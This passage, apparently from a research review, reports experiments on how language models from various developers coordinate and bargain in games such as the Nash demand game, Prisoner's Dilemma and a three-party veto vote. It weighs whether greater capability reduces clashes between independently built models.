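The models played against choices that Mizrahi and co-authors had recorded from university students for a 2020 study, not against each other. The table compares the two GPT-oss models with a person in the same position and with two fixed rules. When both players claimed everything, each lost 20.8 points, so the discs must have been worth 104 in total. The last column, calculated from this total, shows how much of the value the players disagreed about.

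| Player facing the students' choices | Player's payoff | Students' payoff | Share of value in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 36% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.5 | 18.8 | 39% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 28.5 | 32.0 | 30% |
| Rule: give each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 26% |
| Rule: claim every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 53% |

The larger model coordinated better with the students than the smaller model did, but the students received the entire gain. Neither model did as well as the simple rule of giving each disc to the nearer player. More reasoning again made little difference. Averaged over the two models, the combined payoff was 53.1 at the low reasoning setting and 53.6 at the high one.

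A player scored highest by claiming every disc, because the students conceded many of them. If both players did this, they lost points on every disc. Two models that each maximised their own payoff against these students would therefore coordinate poorly with each other. Better prediction of how people play could lead a model to claim more discs, but this would work only as long as the other player kept conceding them.

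### Models from different developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the closest test of independently built systems. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including Battle of the Sexes, Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Nash demand game. Coordination rates ranged from 62 to 85 percent, with no systematic difference between developers.

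This figure is the share of rounds in which the players' choices matched, so two hunters who both chose hare would count as a success. One of the six coordination games was matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so even perfect players would match only half the time.

The models also played most games for ten rounds and could see all previous rounds. Suppose two players of Battle of the Sexes start with no shared expectation and match half the time by chance. If they repeat their choices once they match, they will miss about once on average and match in about 90 percent of the ten rounds. A high match rate over ten rounds therefore doesn't show that the players expected the same equilibrium in the first round. They may only have learned from experience, which players can't do in a game played once.

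In the Nash demand game, models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, demanded between 32 and 41 percent of the pie on average. In play between models, average demands were mostly between 32 and 51 percent. Two players who each demand 32 percent leave 36 percent unclaimed, so demanding too little looks like a larger problem than demanding too much, though averages can hide clashes. Two models that each demand 40 percent half the time and 60 percent the other half would average 50 percent, but they would clash about a quarter of the time, when both demand 60. Affonso does not report how often combined demands exceeded the pie.

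Only 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other. The nine more advanced models played only against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the other player's last move. The results therefore don't show how often two of the strongest models from different companies would clash.

Affonso found much larger differences between models in games where players can help each other at a cost to themselves, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano 1.5 percent. Newer models did not converge on a common cooperation rate. Over successive versions, the rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent among Google's Flash models. Most of the 16 models cooperated no more with other models than with their own copies, and some cooperated less.

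A Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round has only one equilibrium outcome, so these are not failures of equilibrium selection. They do show that developers can produce models that are similarly competent at strategic games but play them differently. Affonso also compared three pairs of models, with one model in each pair reasoning at length before answering. The reasoning models did better in games that require planning several steps ahead, but the effect of reasoning on cooperation varied. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3 percent with it.

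Clifton warned in 2020 that two teams might each train a population of AI agents until its members treat each other fairly, but the two populations could settle on different equilibria and clash when they meet. Testing each population on its own would not reveal the problem. Stastny and colleagues observed such clashes between small, separately trained systems. Affonso tested far more capable models, but not in a way that isolates this kind of disagreement.

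### An offer the proposer should have seen

Some failures to agree have nothing to do with expecting different equilibria. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had copies of the model Qwen3-Next-80B represent three groups. One representative requested a plan, another chose a single plan to put to a vote, and all three voted. Unless everyone voted yes, each group got a fallback payoff. In one game, the options were:

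| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The proposer offered the plan worth 77 to its own group. The requesting group's representative would have got 9 points less than under the fallback, so it voted no and everyone got the fallback. The proposer could have offered the last plan, which was worth 57 to its own group and would have left the other two better off as well.

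The proposer knew all the payoffs and had a reminder that it needed three yes votes, but it reached an agreement that benefited everyone in only 6 of 60 games. Ali then showed another copy of the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, which it could have counted itself. The number of such agreements rose to 31 of 60. This was still no better than choosing a plan at random, since two of the four plans benefited everyone.

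The voters were easy to predict. Across both conditions, they approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the representative whose group would lose rejected each of the other 83. A proposer who expected people to vote in their own interests could have found the best offer by comparing a few numbers. Missing the best offer was a failure of competence that a more capable proposer should avoid.

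Ali's intervention suggests a way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. If showing players a calculation they could have made themselves improves the outcome, they were reasoning badly. In the demand game, Ann has no such calculation to make.

### From language models to perfect reasoners

The experiments give some support to the idea that capability reduces conflict. More capable players should be less likely to overlook a mutual gain or a safe random strategy, and they may notice a useful label more quickly. Many failures of current models are oversights like these, so current models probably fail more often than perfect reasoners would.

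Perfect reasoners may agree less often than copies do. Copies share their training, and with it habits that reasoning alone does not determine, such as choosing Ontario over Florida. Two perfect reasoners with different histories may not share those habits, even though, like copies, neither makes mistakes that the other would not. Even copies can clash if their shared habit is a bad one for the game, such as each demanding 60 from a pie of 100.

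Independently developed models may share more conventions if their developers train them on similar text. They might then coordinate as reliably as two natives of the same city, but this would be because of their common background rather than their capability.

A more direct test would pair strong models from different developers in one-shot bargaining games with complete information, vary how long they reason, and count how often their demands are incompatible. If incompatible demands became rarer when the models reasoned longer, researchers would still need to check whether the models had found a better argument or had just learned the same convention.
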